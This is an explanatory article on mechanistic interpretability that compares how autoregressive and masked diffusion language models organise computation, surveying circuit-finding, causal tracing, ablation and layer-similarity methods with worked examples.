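# Specialised and distributed computation in language models, and how the training objective shapes where it sits

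## Two ways of generating text, and what a circuit is

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Most of the well-known ones are autoregressive, which means they predict the next word from the words so far, append it and repeat. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using whatever text is visible on either side of each blank. (Papers shorten the name to MDM, or use the wider terms DLM and dLLM.) Both kinds usually run on a transformer, and a model of one kind can match a model of the other on many standard tests, but they may work differently inside. Some studies report that an autoregressive model relies on a few highly specialised parts for a given task, while a masked diffusion model spreads the task over many parts and does some of it in different layers. Other studies find specialised mechanisms in diffusion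 models, or distributed ones in autoregressive models. To follow this disagreement, readers need to know how the two kinds of model compute and learn, and what researchers mean by a circuit.

### Inside a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the term residual stream for the running vector at each token position. No layer overwrites this vector; each one adds something to it. For position $i$ and layer $l$,

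$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ is the output of its MLP, or feed-forward block. Heads and MLPs are the network's components. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

An MLP works on each position separately, so only attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head compares a query from its own position with a key from every position it can attend to, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and writes a weighted mixture of information from those positions into the residual stream at its own position. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats each head as two parts, one that sets which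 positions the head reads from and one that sets what it writes. Because the outputs of all components are added together, a researcher can delete one component's contribution, or replace it with an average, and see what the model loses. Most of the causal evidence about circuits rests on some version of this method, called ablation.

The attention mask determines which positions a head can attend to. A causal mask limits the head to its own position and earlier ones, while bidirectional attention lets it attend to the whole sequence. In the sentence "She locked the door before leaving", the vector at "locked" can only hold information about "She" and "locked" under a causal mask. With bidirectional attention, it can also hold information about "leaving" after one layer.

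### The two training objectives

The training objective is the loss that training minimises. For an autoregressive model it follows from splitting the probability of a text into one factor per token, each conditional on the tokens before it. With $L$ tokens $x^1,\dots,x^L$ and network weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\left(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1}\right)\right]$$

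The causal mask reduces the computation this takes. It prevents each position from using later tokens, so one pass over the example sentence produces a prediction at every position without revealing the answer: "locked" from "She", "the" from "She locked", and so on to "leaving".

The masked diffusion loss needs a random step first. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, draw a mask rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and replace each token, independently and with probability $t$, by a mask symbol M. Call the set of masked positions $B$ and the damaged text $\tilde{x}$. The network receives $\tilde{x}$ and predicts the original tokens at all the positions in $B$ together:

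$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,B}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in B}-\log p_\theta\left(x^i \mid \tilde{x}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over masked positions only, so visible tokens contribute nothing. There is no causal mask.

Suppose $t$ is 0.5 and the draw hides three of the six words, leaving "She □ the □ before □". If the network gives "locked", "door" and "leaving" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, their negative logarithms add up to about 4.6. The factor $1/t$ doubles that to 9.2. As *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains, the factor offsets the expected number of masked positions, so when half the tokens are hidden, each hidden one counts twice. Each blank therefore counts for more when nearly everything around it is visible. The loss is also an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text. Nie and colleagues use this bound to distinguish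 their model from older masked language models such as BERT, which hide a fixed share of the tokens and were not designed as full generators of text.

An autoregressive model always has to predict "locked" from "She". A masked diffusion model may be trained with any of the 63 combinations of hidden tokens in this six-token sentence, so it has to predict "locked" sometimes from "She", sometimes from "the door before leaving", and sometimes from nothing. This variety might make a component that depends on one particular neighbour less useful, but the formula does not require that, so we can only find out by examining the network's internals. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) make the general point in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* that a new objective does not by itself guarantee a new internal mechanism.

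### Writing by filling in blanks

To produce the example sentence, an autoregressive model runs once per token, and every word it emits is final. A masked diffusion model runs on the whole row of blanks, however many passes the user allows. In the procedure of Nie and colleagues, each pass moves the mask rate from $t$ down to some lower value $s$. The model predicts every blank, then masks a fraction $s/t$ of its predictions again, choosing those in which it has the least confidence. With six tokens and three equal steps, the fractions are two thirds, one half and zero, so two words survive each pass. An invented run might go like this:

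| Pass | Input to the model | Predictions kept | Blanks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | She, the | 4 |
| 2 | She □ the □ □ □ | door, before | 2 |
| 3 | She □ the door before □ | locked, leaving | 0 |

A weakness of the method shows in the last pass, where the model fills both remaining blanks at once and neither choice can depend on the other. "Locked … before leaving" and "unlocked … before entering" are both sensible, but a model that samples the two blanks independently may write that she locked the door before entering. More passes reduce this risk but take more time, a trade-off that the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also describes in its own model. With six passes, the model would fill in one word per pass, as an autoregressive model does, but in an order that depends on its confidence.

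A diffusion model therefore runs several computations per answer, on inputs that change between passes, and a component may matter in one pass but not in the next.

### Models from scratch and converted models

LLaDA, built by Nie and colleagues, is the standard example of a diffusion model trained from scratch. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. Its design is close to that of LLaMA-3-8B, Meta's autoregressive model, except that it has no causal mask and its attention and MLP blocks differ somewhat in size. This makes the two models natural to compare, but they share no training history, and LLaMA-3 was trained on more than six times as much text.

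Converting a finished autoregressive model into a diffusion model takes less compute than training one from scratch. The conversion lets each position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, and continues training with the masked loss. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, Dream, which starts from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and trains on 580 billion further tokens. DiffuLLaMA was converted from LLaMA-2 in the same way, and the smaller DiffuGPT from GPT-2.

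Conversion leaves most of the network's design unchanged. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) describes a typical recipe that changes the transformer only by switching from causal to bidirectional attention, together with a one-token shift. In an autoregressive model, the vector at position $i$ predicts the token at position $i+1$, whereas an ordinary masked model predicts each hidden token at its own position. Dream keeps the autoregressive arrangement, so it predicts the blank in "She □ the" from the vector at "She". *TESS 2* (2025) uses the same shift in another conversion and notes that DiffuLLaMA also benefited from it. In some models, then, a researcher who looks for the prediction at the blank itself will be looking one position too late.

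In Dream, Ye and colleagues also depart from the plain loss by replacing $1/t$ with a separate weight for each blank. This weight grows with the number of visible tokens and depends on how near they are to the blank. Converting a model therefore changes the objective, the attention mask and the training data together, and the details of the conversion may matter too. Kong and colleagues compare Dream and DiffuLLaMA with the models they came from, and attribute the differences they find to the whole adaptation process rather than to any single change.

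Diffusion models converted from autoregressive models have become common. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested five large diffusion models. Three started from autoregressive weights, one started from an earlier diffusion model, and only LLaDA was trained from scratch. LLaDA2.0 shares LLaDA's name, but Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025, *LLaDA2.0*) made it by converting autoregressive models and scaling the result up to 100 billion parameters.

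By late 2026, diffusion models are in commercial use, mainly where speed matters. Inception released Mercury 3 in October. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it produces more than 1,000 tokens a second, and early customers use it for customer support, tutoring, search and web navigation. Outsiders cannot analyse Mercury's circuits because its weights are not public. DiffusionGemma is an open model that Google DeepMind converted from Gemma 4, which has 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of them active for any one token. DiffusionGemma writes blocks of 256 tokens in around 12 passes each. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026), a November paper on faster decoding, uses DiffusionGemma and LLaDA 2.1 mini as its test models.

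DiffusionGemma starts each block as random words from the vocabulary instead of blanks, so it is not strictly a masked diffusion model. Its attention is bidirectional inside the block but causal over the finished text before it. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that every token in the block can change at every pass, so the model can revise a word that a LLaDA-style procedure would have made final. Most of the circuit evidence comes from older and smaller models, mainly LLaDA, Dream and DiffuLLaMA. It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to models that work in blocks and keep rewriting them.

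### Circuits

The obvious continuation of the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" is "Mary". Kong and colleagues use this sentence as an example of indirect object identification, a task for which Wang and colleagues had already worked out a mechanism in GPT-2 small. That model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it is small enough to study head by head. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, it assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

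The mechanism finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat. At the final "to", another group of heads reads that signal and steers a third group, the name movers, away from both occurrences of "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately. When they fed a name through a name mover, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head.

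A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Wang and colleagues draw the whole model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and look for the part responsible for the task. To test a candidate circuit, they replace the output of each head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name repeats. A correct circuit should do the task about as well as the full model, include every component the model uses for the task, and contain no unused ones. Their circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of these tests, so even this detailed circuit is an approximation. Studies of larger models often apply a weaker standard, keeping only the connections that score highest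 on some measure of influence.

Whether a computation counts as concentrated depends a good deal on the unit of measurement. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, but Wang and colleagues put it at 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

Given the same prompt, a masked diffusion model can fill the one blank after "to" in a single pass. The text to the left of the blank already determines the answer, so bidirectional attention adds no new evidence. It does add new paths for information, because the first "John" can attend forward to the second, which the causal mask forbids. The diffusion model could therefore keep the old circuit or learn another that gives the same answer, and its accuracy alone would not show which it uses.

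A few of the 26 heads are induction heads, a type found in many models. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head raises the probability of B. After "Ada Okafor opened the meeting. Later, Ada", it favours "Okafor". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines the type by this copying behaviour, which includes attending to the token that followed the earlier match. In an autoregressive model, this takes two steps in different layers. First, a head in an earlier layer records at "Okafor" that the preceding token was "Ada". Then the induction head, at the second "Ada", attends to the position with that record and copies "Okafor" forward. The record has to be at "Okafor" because the causal mask prevents the vector at the first "Ada" from containing information about later tokens. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*,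 found that small models with one layer barely learn induction while those with two or more do, and that masked diffusion models learn a version that works from either side.

Even a well-defined component can do more than one job. In the circuit for "John and Mary", the induction heads help mark the repeated name but do not supply the answer. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe another type of induction head, which copies whole words or concepts in parallel with the token-level heads. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

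### Three meanings of "distributed"

It is easy to run together several different claims under the word "distributed".

A task can be distributed over many heads and MLPs, with each contributing a little and none being decisive. The opposite is specialisation, in which a few components perform most of the task and each has an identifiable role, as the name movers do.

A task can also be distributed over layers, which is separate from how many heads it uses. A specialised circuit of three heads can be spread over layers 2, 10 and 20, and a diffuse circuit of a hundred heads can sit entirely in layer 5. The usual summary, an average layer number, shows where the work is centred but not how widely it is spread. Work split equally between layers 1 and 19 has the same average as work done entirely in layer 10.

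Finally, a model can have redundant components, several of which could each do the same job. Wang and colleagues found "backup" name movers in GPT-2 small that do not normally move the name to the output, but take over when researchers knock out the regular ones.

Removing one component at a time doesn't show whether a task is spread over many components or has redundant copies. Performance barely changes whether the researcher removes one of a hundred small contributors or one of three interchangeable copies. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to remove components in groups. Performance should then decline gradually if the task is spread out, but hold up until the last copy is removed if the copies are redundant. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLPs in GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did well on the names task, except when they removed the first. When they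 knocked out all the MLPs after the first, it failed. Either many small contributions or redundant copies would explain that result, and nobody has fully worked out which is responsible.

Early evidence suggests that changing the training objective can alter how concentrated a computation is without altering which layers hold it. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced the recall of facts to the same place in both kinds of model, but found the effect there weaker and more diffuse in the diffusion models. Kong and colleagues found weaker specialisation in their converted models on all four of their tasks, but a pronounced move towards earlier layers only on the two tasks whose answers depend on the whole sequence.

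## How specialisation and depth are measured

Kong and colleagues based their findings on scores for the connections between components. Park and Jo corrupted the input, then restored internal states one place at a time to see which restorations recovered the answer. Other researchers delete components, compare the vectors that successive layers produce, or skip whole layers. Each method measures something different, so two of them can give opposite impressions of the same model without either being wrong.

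### Scoring the connections

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates how much each connection contributes to a model's preference for the right answer. It compares the model's runs on a clean prompt and a corrupted one. For the names task, the clean prompt might be "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Sally", which makes "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. The prompts are otherwise identical, so differences between the two runs come from the information about which name repeats.

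The direct way to score a connection is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, gives one connection the value it had on the corrupted prompt, and measures how far the preference for "Mary" falls. Each connection needs its own run. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, counted 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, where each component connects to every later one and a head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. Counting the same way gives about 936,000 for a model with 28 layers of 28 heads, the size of Qwen2.5-7B.

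Plain edge attribution patching, which dates from 2023, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in a component's output between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss responds to a small change in that output. The estimate fails where the loss is flat. Suppose the loss is zero whenever a component's output is 1 or more, and rises to 1 as the output falls from 1 to 0. If the output is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting it raises the loss by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

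Hanna and colleagues fixed this in 2024 by averaging the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$,

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts as vectors, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on each, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. They used five steps. If the output in the example moves evenly between its two values, the five gradients fall at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first is non-zero, and the score comes to 0.6. More steps would bring it towards the true value of 1.

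Because of the averaging, high scores on many connections can mean either that components share a computation or that they duplicate each other. If two components supply the same signal and either alone would be enough, each receives a score of 0.5 with enough steps, the same score each would get if it supplied half the signal.

Researchers then choose which connections to keep. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search to find circuits that contained 1–2% of the model's connections and recovered at least 85% of its performance. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes a search for the smallest circuit that retains 80% of the model's performance. Kong and colleagues instead keep the 1,000 connections with the largest absolute scores in every model, about 0.1% of those in Qwen. A fixed number makes two models easy to compare, but it doesn't guarantee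 that the retained connections can do the task, so Kong and colleagues call the result a top-attribution subgraph. Ranking by absolute value also keeps connections that work against the right answer.

For a diffusion model, the mask tokens stay in the same places in both prompts, and only visible words change. In Countdown, where the model must build an equation that reaches a target number, the scores are averaged over 12 or 13 passes. More than 70% of the selected components stay the same from pass to pass, but averaging can still hide a connection that matters in only one pass.

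### Which circuit-finding methods lead

Newer methods have overtaken EAP-IG. The usual test is *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods with a public leaderboard and a private test set. It grades circuits of many sizes by a quantity called faithfulness,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's margin in favour of the right answer, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it corrupted, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything corrupted. The benchmark's CPR score is the area under $f$ as the circuit grows, and higher is better. Its CMD score is the area between $f$ and 1, which penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse.

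*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of a competition on this benchmark. An average of four scoring methods did best on CPR, scoring 2.43 on the names task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Discarding connections whose scores change sign between samples of the data worked especially well on CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keep the patching formula but change how gradients pass back through the network.

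*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) has since reported the highest average CPR, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method learns a score for each connection. At each step it draws a random budget $k$, keeps roughly the top $k$ connections clean, corrupts the rest, and adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the right answer. Because the budget keeps changing, the final ranking has to work for small circuits as well as large ones.

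Arora and colleagues also point out two weaknesses of CPR. The margin has no upper limit, so an overperforming circuit of one size can make up for failures at others. Large circuits also dominate the area, because half of it lies between keeping half the connections and keeping all of them. The 0.1% budget that Kong and colleagues use on Qwen is the smallest size the benchmark tests, and it hardly affects the score. Arora and colleagues therefore add a measure called compactness, which spaces circuit sizes logarithmically and counts how often the circuit favours the right answer. A bigger gap for the present topic is that the benchmark's four language models are all autoregressive, so its leaderboard doesn't show how accurate any of these methods is on a diffusion model.

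### Comparing two sets of connections

Edge overlap measures how far two models use the same connections. It is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets,

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two sets of 1,000 connections that share $s$ of them score $s/(2000 - s)$. The score can make the overlap seem smaller than it is, since two sets with half their connections in common score only 0.33. For Qwen and Dream, Kong and colleagues report 0.193 on the names task and 0.008 on Countdown, which correspond to about 324 and 16 shared connections.

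Two random sets of 1,000 drawn from 936,000 connections would share about one, giving an overlap of 0.0005. Even the Countdown figure is about fifteen times that. But chance is easy to exceed, because some connections, such as those from late components to the output, tend to score highly on any task.

A stricter test measures how much the overlap varies when the model stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran circuit discovery on fixed models and found that small changes to the data or settings gave very different circuits. Low overlap between two models may therefore come partly from the discovery procedure, and researchers can only judge how much by repeating it on each model. Some methods are more stable than others. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a method called CEAP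 gives circuits at least as stable as those from EAP-IG when researchers resample the data.

The measured overlap also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. When Kong and colleagues swapped in the other name from the sentence, the overlap between Qwen and Dream on the names task rose from 0.193 to 0.390, or from about 324 shared connections to about 561, even though the models were unchanged. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that circuits with different connections can do the same computation.

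Kong and colleagues also compare the 100 highest-scoring components in each model, and chance accounts for much more of the overlap here. Qwen has 812 heads and MLPs, so two random sets of 100 would share about 12, a Jaccard similarity of 0.066. If the 0.105 reported for Qwen and Dream on the names task is also a Jaccard similarity, like the figure for connections, the two models share about 19 components, modestly more than the 12 expected by chance.

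### Averaging over depth

The centre of gravity summarises where in the network the retained connections lie. Kong and colleagues give each component a score $s(v)$, the sum of the scores of all retained connections into and out of it. They add these up within each layer to get $A_l$, then take the weighted average of the layer numbers:

$$\text{CoG} = \frac{\sum_l l\, A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

If layers 2, 10 and 20 hold attributions of 5, 3 and 2, the centre of gravity is (10 + 30 + 40)/10 = 8, even though layer 8 has no attribution. A single connection from layer 2 to layer 20 counts once at each end, so its centre of gravity is 11.

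The centre of gravity is an average, so it does not show how widely the computation is spread across layers. A centre of gravity of 14 could mean that all the work is done at layer 14 or that it is split evenly between layers 0 and 28. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure of spread such as the standard deviation, which is 0 layers in the first case and 14 in the second. An average near the first or last layer is more informative than one near the middle. For example, Dream's centre of gravity on Countdown is 4.8, so if all attributions are positive, at most 24% of the attribution can be at layer 20 or later.

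It is unclear whether the scores are all positive. Kong and colleagues select connections by absolute score, but their formula for $s(v)$ adds the scores without taking absolute values. If the scores keep their signs at that stage, those of helpful and harmful connections cancel out, and the result is not a true average position.

The "relative" centre of gravity has a smaller problem. It should run from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top, but Kong and colleagues divide by 32 for Qwen and Dream, whose last layer is number 27. Qwen's 17.5 on the names task therefore becomes 0.55 instead of 0.65. Comparisons between Qwen and Dream still hold, because both have the same number of layers.

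### Reading a component through the vocabulary

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, shows which tokens an intermediate vector points towards. It applies the model's output matrix to that vector, such as the output of one head, instead of to the final residual stream. Kong and colleagues use it on the 100 highest-scoring components in each model and compute several measures from the top $K$ tokens. Here $T_K$ denotes those tokens and $l_i$ is the logit of token $i$.

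NameFrac@K is the fraction of those tokens that are personal names. The logit gap is the distance between the best token and the runner-up:

$$\text{LogitGap} = l_{(1)} - l_{(2)}$$

Entropy measures how evenly the component spreads its preference over the top tokens, after a softmax turns their logits into probabilities $p_i$:

$$H = -\sum_{i \in T_K} p_i \log p_i$$

It is zero if one token takes everything, and $\log K$ if all $K$ are equal. To measure selective amplification, which is how strongly a component favours names over the other tokens in its list, they use a quantity they call ΔLME. With $\mathcal{N}$ as the set of name tokens,

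$$\Delta\text{LME} = \text{LME}(T_K \cap \mathcal{N}) - \text{LME}(T_K \setminus \mathcal{N}), \qquad \text{LME}(S) = \log\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} e^{l_i}$$

Taking the mean inside the logarithm prevents a longer list of names from raising the result by length alone. Here are two invented components with the same four top tokens:

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for "Mary", "Anna", "table", "the" | 6, 3, 2, 1 | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 |
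| NameFrac@4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logit gap | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Entropy (maximum 1.39) | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| ΔLME | 3.7 | 0.2 |

Both list the same number of names, but only A strongly favours one. Kong and colleagues can therefore find more names among Dream's top tokens than among Qwen's and still describe Dream as less specialised.

All four measures describe one component's preferences over tokens, not how many components a task uses. A model could do a whole task with one component whose top tokens are nearly tied, or with fifty that each strongly favour "Mary". The share of attribution held by the top components measures concentration more directly. Kong and colleagues give one figure for this, more than 65% for the top 100.

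The logit gap also depends on scale, since doubling the length of a component's output vector doubles the gap without changing the order of the tokens. Scales differ widely between models. Among the example components that Kong and colleagues list for Countdown, the most strongly aligned has a mean logit of 51 in Qwen and 6 in LLaMA-2. The lens also does not suit every component. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, some heads only signal to other heads that a name has occurred twice, and that signal need not resemble any word.

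ΔLME contrasts names with other words, so it is only meaningful where the answer is a name. Kong and colleagues also computed it for Greater-Than, whose answers are years, and for Semantic Infilling, whose answers are missing phrases, but it is not very informative about either task. They report medians over components for the names task but means for these two, so the figures are not directly comparable.

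### Causal tracing

Causal tracing looks for the places where restoring an internal state is enough to bring a lost answer back. The procedure dates from 2022, and Park and Jo adapted it to diffusion models. Each fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" followed by "Paris", takes three kinds of run:

1. The clean run uses the intact prompt and stores the internal state at every token and layer.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model usually loses the answer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of subject embeddings in that model.
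3. The restored run uses the same noisy input, but puts back the clean value at one token and layer.

The normalised indirect effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back, averaged over many facts:

$$100 \times \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.38 after a restoration, the restoration recovers 0.33 of the 0.55 drop, an effect of 60%. Dividing by the drop puts the effects for more and less confident models on the same scale. The ratio becomes unstable when the drop is small, so Park and Jo excluded facts with a clean probability below 0.1 when they compared models at equal confidence.

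A diffusion model predicts tokens at masked positions, so the researchers append eight mask tokens to the prompt and read the answer at the first one. They use a single forward pass, because repeated passes would mix up the contributions of different layers. The result therefore describes only the first step of generation.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) corrupts the subject with mask tokens instead of noise. The clean input masks the answer, and the corrupted input masks the subject too. A masked diffusion model processes masked inputs throughout training and generation but never noisy embeddings, so masking is less likely to cause odd behaviour unrelated to the fact. It also doesn't require choosing a noise level. But an ordinary autoregressive model has no mask token, so noise is easier to use when comparing the two kinds of model under the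 same treatment. Masking the subject also gives a diffusion model more masked tokens to fill in, so it changes the task slightly as well as removing information.

Swapping one name for another, as in EAP-IG, is a more selective corruption than noise or masking. Both prompts have a name in the same place, so a component that only detects that a person is mentioned behaves similarly in both and scores close to zero. Noise and masks remove that information too, so a trace that uses noise may highlight more of the network than an attribution map based on a swap, even in the same model.

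The restoration window can also distort the results. A single attention or MLP block usually adds too little to recover the answer, so Park and Jo restore ten neighbouring layers together when they trace either type of block. This blurs differences between layers and can create structure that isn't there. Guo and colleagues used ten-layer windows on LLaDA and found two peaks, one early and one around layers 18 to 25. When they tested layers one at a time, the late peak broke up into many small contributions.

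Park and Jo compared their traces with a gradient-based score for each MLP and with a test that sets MLP outputs to zero. The layer profiles agreed closely, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98 in LLaDA and Dream. This is good evidence that the location does not depend on the noise, though all three comparisons used ten-layer windows.

### Ablation, and what to put in the gap

A researcher who removes a component has to replace its output with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resampling ablation uses its output on a different prompt, such as a corrupted version of the original.

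The choice matters because many components produce a large, constant output whatever the prompt. Imagine a head whose output is always about 5, with small variations that carry no useful information. Mean ablation removes only the variations, so the model still works, but zero ablation also removes the constant that later layers rely on, so the model may fail. Hanna and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid zeros, and consider means a reasonable alternative to values from a corrupted prompt.

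Kong and colleagues used zero ablation to test whether Dream's early layers matter for Countdown. They compared the damage with that from ablating random dimensions and from ablations in layers 16 to 24. Zero ablation needs controls like these. The strictest control would be to ablate random components in the same early layers, because damage at layer 3 passes through every layer above it.

Ablation can also run in either direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish noising, which corrupts one component in a clean run to test whether the model needs it, from denoising, which restores one component in a corrupted run to test whether it is enough. Causal tracing is a form of denoising. The two directions can help to separate redundancy from other arrangements:

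| How two components share a job | Corrupt one | Restore one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough alone | No loss | Full recovery |
| Both are necessary | Full loss | No recovery |
| Each adds half | Half the loss | Half the recovery |

Real networks are messier, but a component that nobody misses when it is gone, yet restores the answer by itself, probably has a spare.

To test a whole circuit, researchers also have to decide which connections count as part of it. Many studies preserve every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this lenient rule can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with preserving only the selected connections.

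### Similarity between layers, and skipping them

The remaining methods need no corrupted prompt, because they look at how much each layer changes the residual stream on ordinary text. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, use the cosine similarity between the vectors at successive layers. For token $i$,

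$$\text{sim}_l^{(i)} = \frac{h_l^{(i)} \cdot h_{l+1}^{(i)}}{\lVert h_l^{(i)} \rVert\, \lVert h_{l+1}^{(i)} \rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means the layer leaves the stream's direction unchanged. Values close to 1 are normal, since each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, but the layer can still make a considerable change. At a similarity of 0.95, for example, it may have added a perpendicular vector a third as long as the stream.

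Goel and colleagues preferred this measure to centred kernel alignment, a common alternative that compares whole batches of examples and cannot be applied to a single token. The cosine ignores length, so a layer that doubles the residual stream without changing its direction scores 1. They therefore checked length separately and found that it grows little over the first 60–70% of layers and steeply after that, so the cosine describes the early layers more fully than the late ones.

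High similarity suggests that a layer is dispensable, and layer skipping tests this. The algorithm ranks layers by how little they change the stream and selects them in that order, excluding any layer next to one already selected, until it reaches its quota. The model then runs without the selected layers, so the input to each goes unchanged to the next layer. If five layers have similarities of 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.93 and 0.96 and the quota is two, the algorithm selects layer 2, excludes its neighbours 3 and 1, and selects layer 5.

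If the model still does well, it did not need that set of layers. They may have been doing nothing, or other layers may have compensated for their removal. Because of the rule about neighbours, the test never removes a solid block of early layers. Each model has its own list, so two models with the same quota may lose layers at quite different depths.

Attribution is specific to a task in a way that neither method is. It covers only what distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one, while similarity covers everything a layer does to a token, most of which may have no bearing on the answer. A layer could barely change the residual stream's direction and still add the small piece of information that determines whether the model answers "John" or "Mary".

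### Which sense of "distributed" each method detects

| Method | Spread over components | Spread over layers | Redundant copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-attribution subgraph | Detects, down to the cut-off | Detects, if the full layer profile is available | Misses: copies look like small contributors |
| Edge overlap | Misses: measures only shared connections | Misses | Misses |
| Centre of gravity | Misses | Detects a move of the average, misses the width | Misses |
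| Logit gap, entropy, ΔLME | Indirect: measures how focused each component is | Misses | Misses |
| Causal tracing | Partly: separates attention from MLPs, not head from head | Detects, blurred by the restoration window | Partly: one restored copy can recover the answer |
| Ablation of one component | Detects a decisive component, misses many small ones | Misses, unless repeated layer by layer | Misses: a spare hides the loss |
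| Ablation in growing groups | Detects, as a gradual decline | Detects, if the groups follow layers | Detects, as a late collapse |
| Cosine similarity of layers | Misses | Detects which layers turn the stream, for text in general | Misses |
| Layer skipping | Misses | Detects layers the model can do without | Partly: cannot tell a spare layer from an idle one |

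## The case that diffusion training reorganises computation

Kong and colleagues argue that converting an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model reorganises its computation. On their account, the converted model keeps its old circuits for tasks it can solve from left to right and builds new ones in the early layers for tasks that involve the whole sequence. On both kinds of task, it relies less on a few specialised components than the original did.

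Researchers compared two autoregressive models with the diffusion models converted from them, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. Each attention head in a converted model starts with the weights of the same head in its parent, so researchers can check whether it still does the same job. Separately trained models such as LLaMA-3 and LLaDA are harder to compare this way. Chance largely determines which head does which job in each model, so head 5 of layer 10 in one has no particular relation to the head in the same position in the other.

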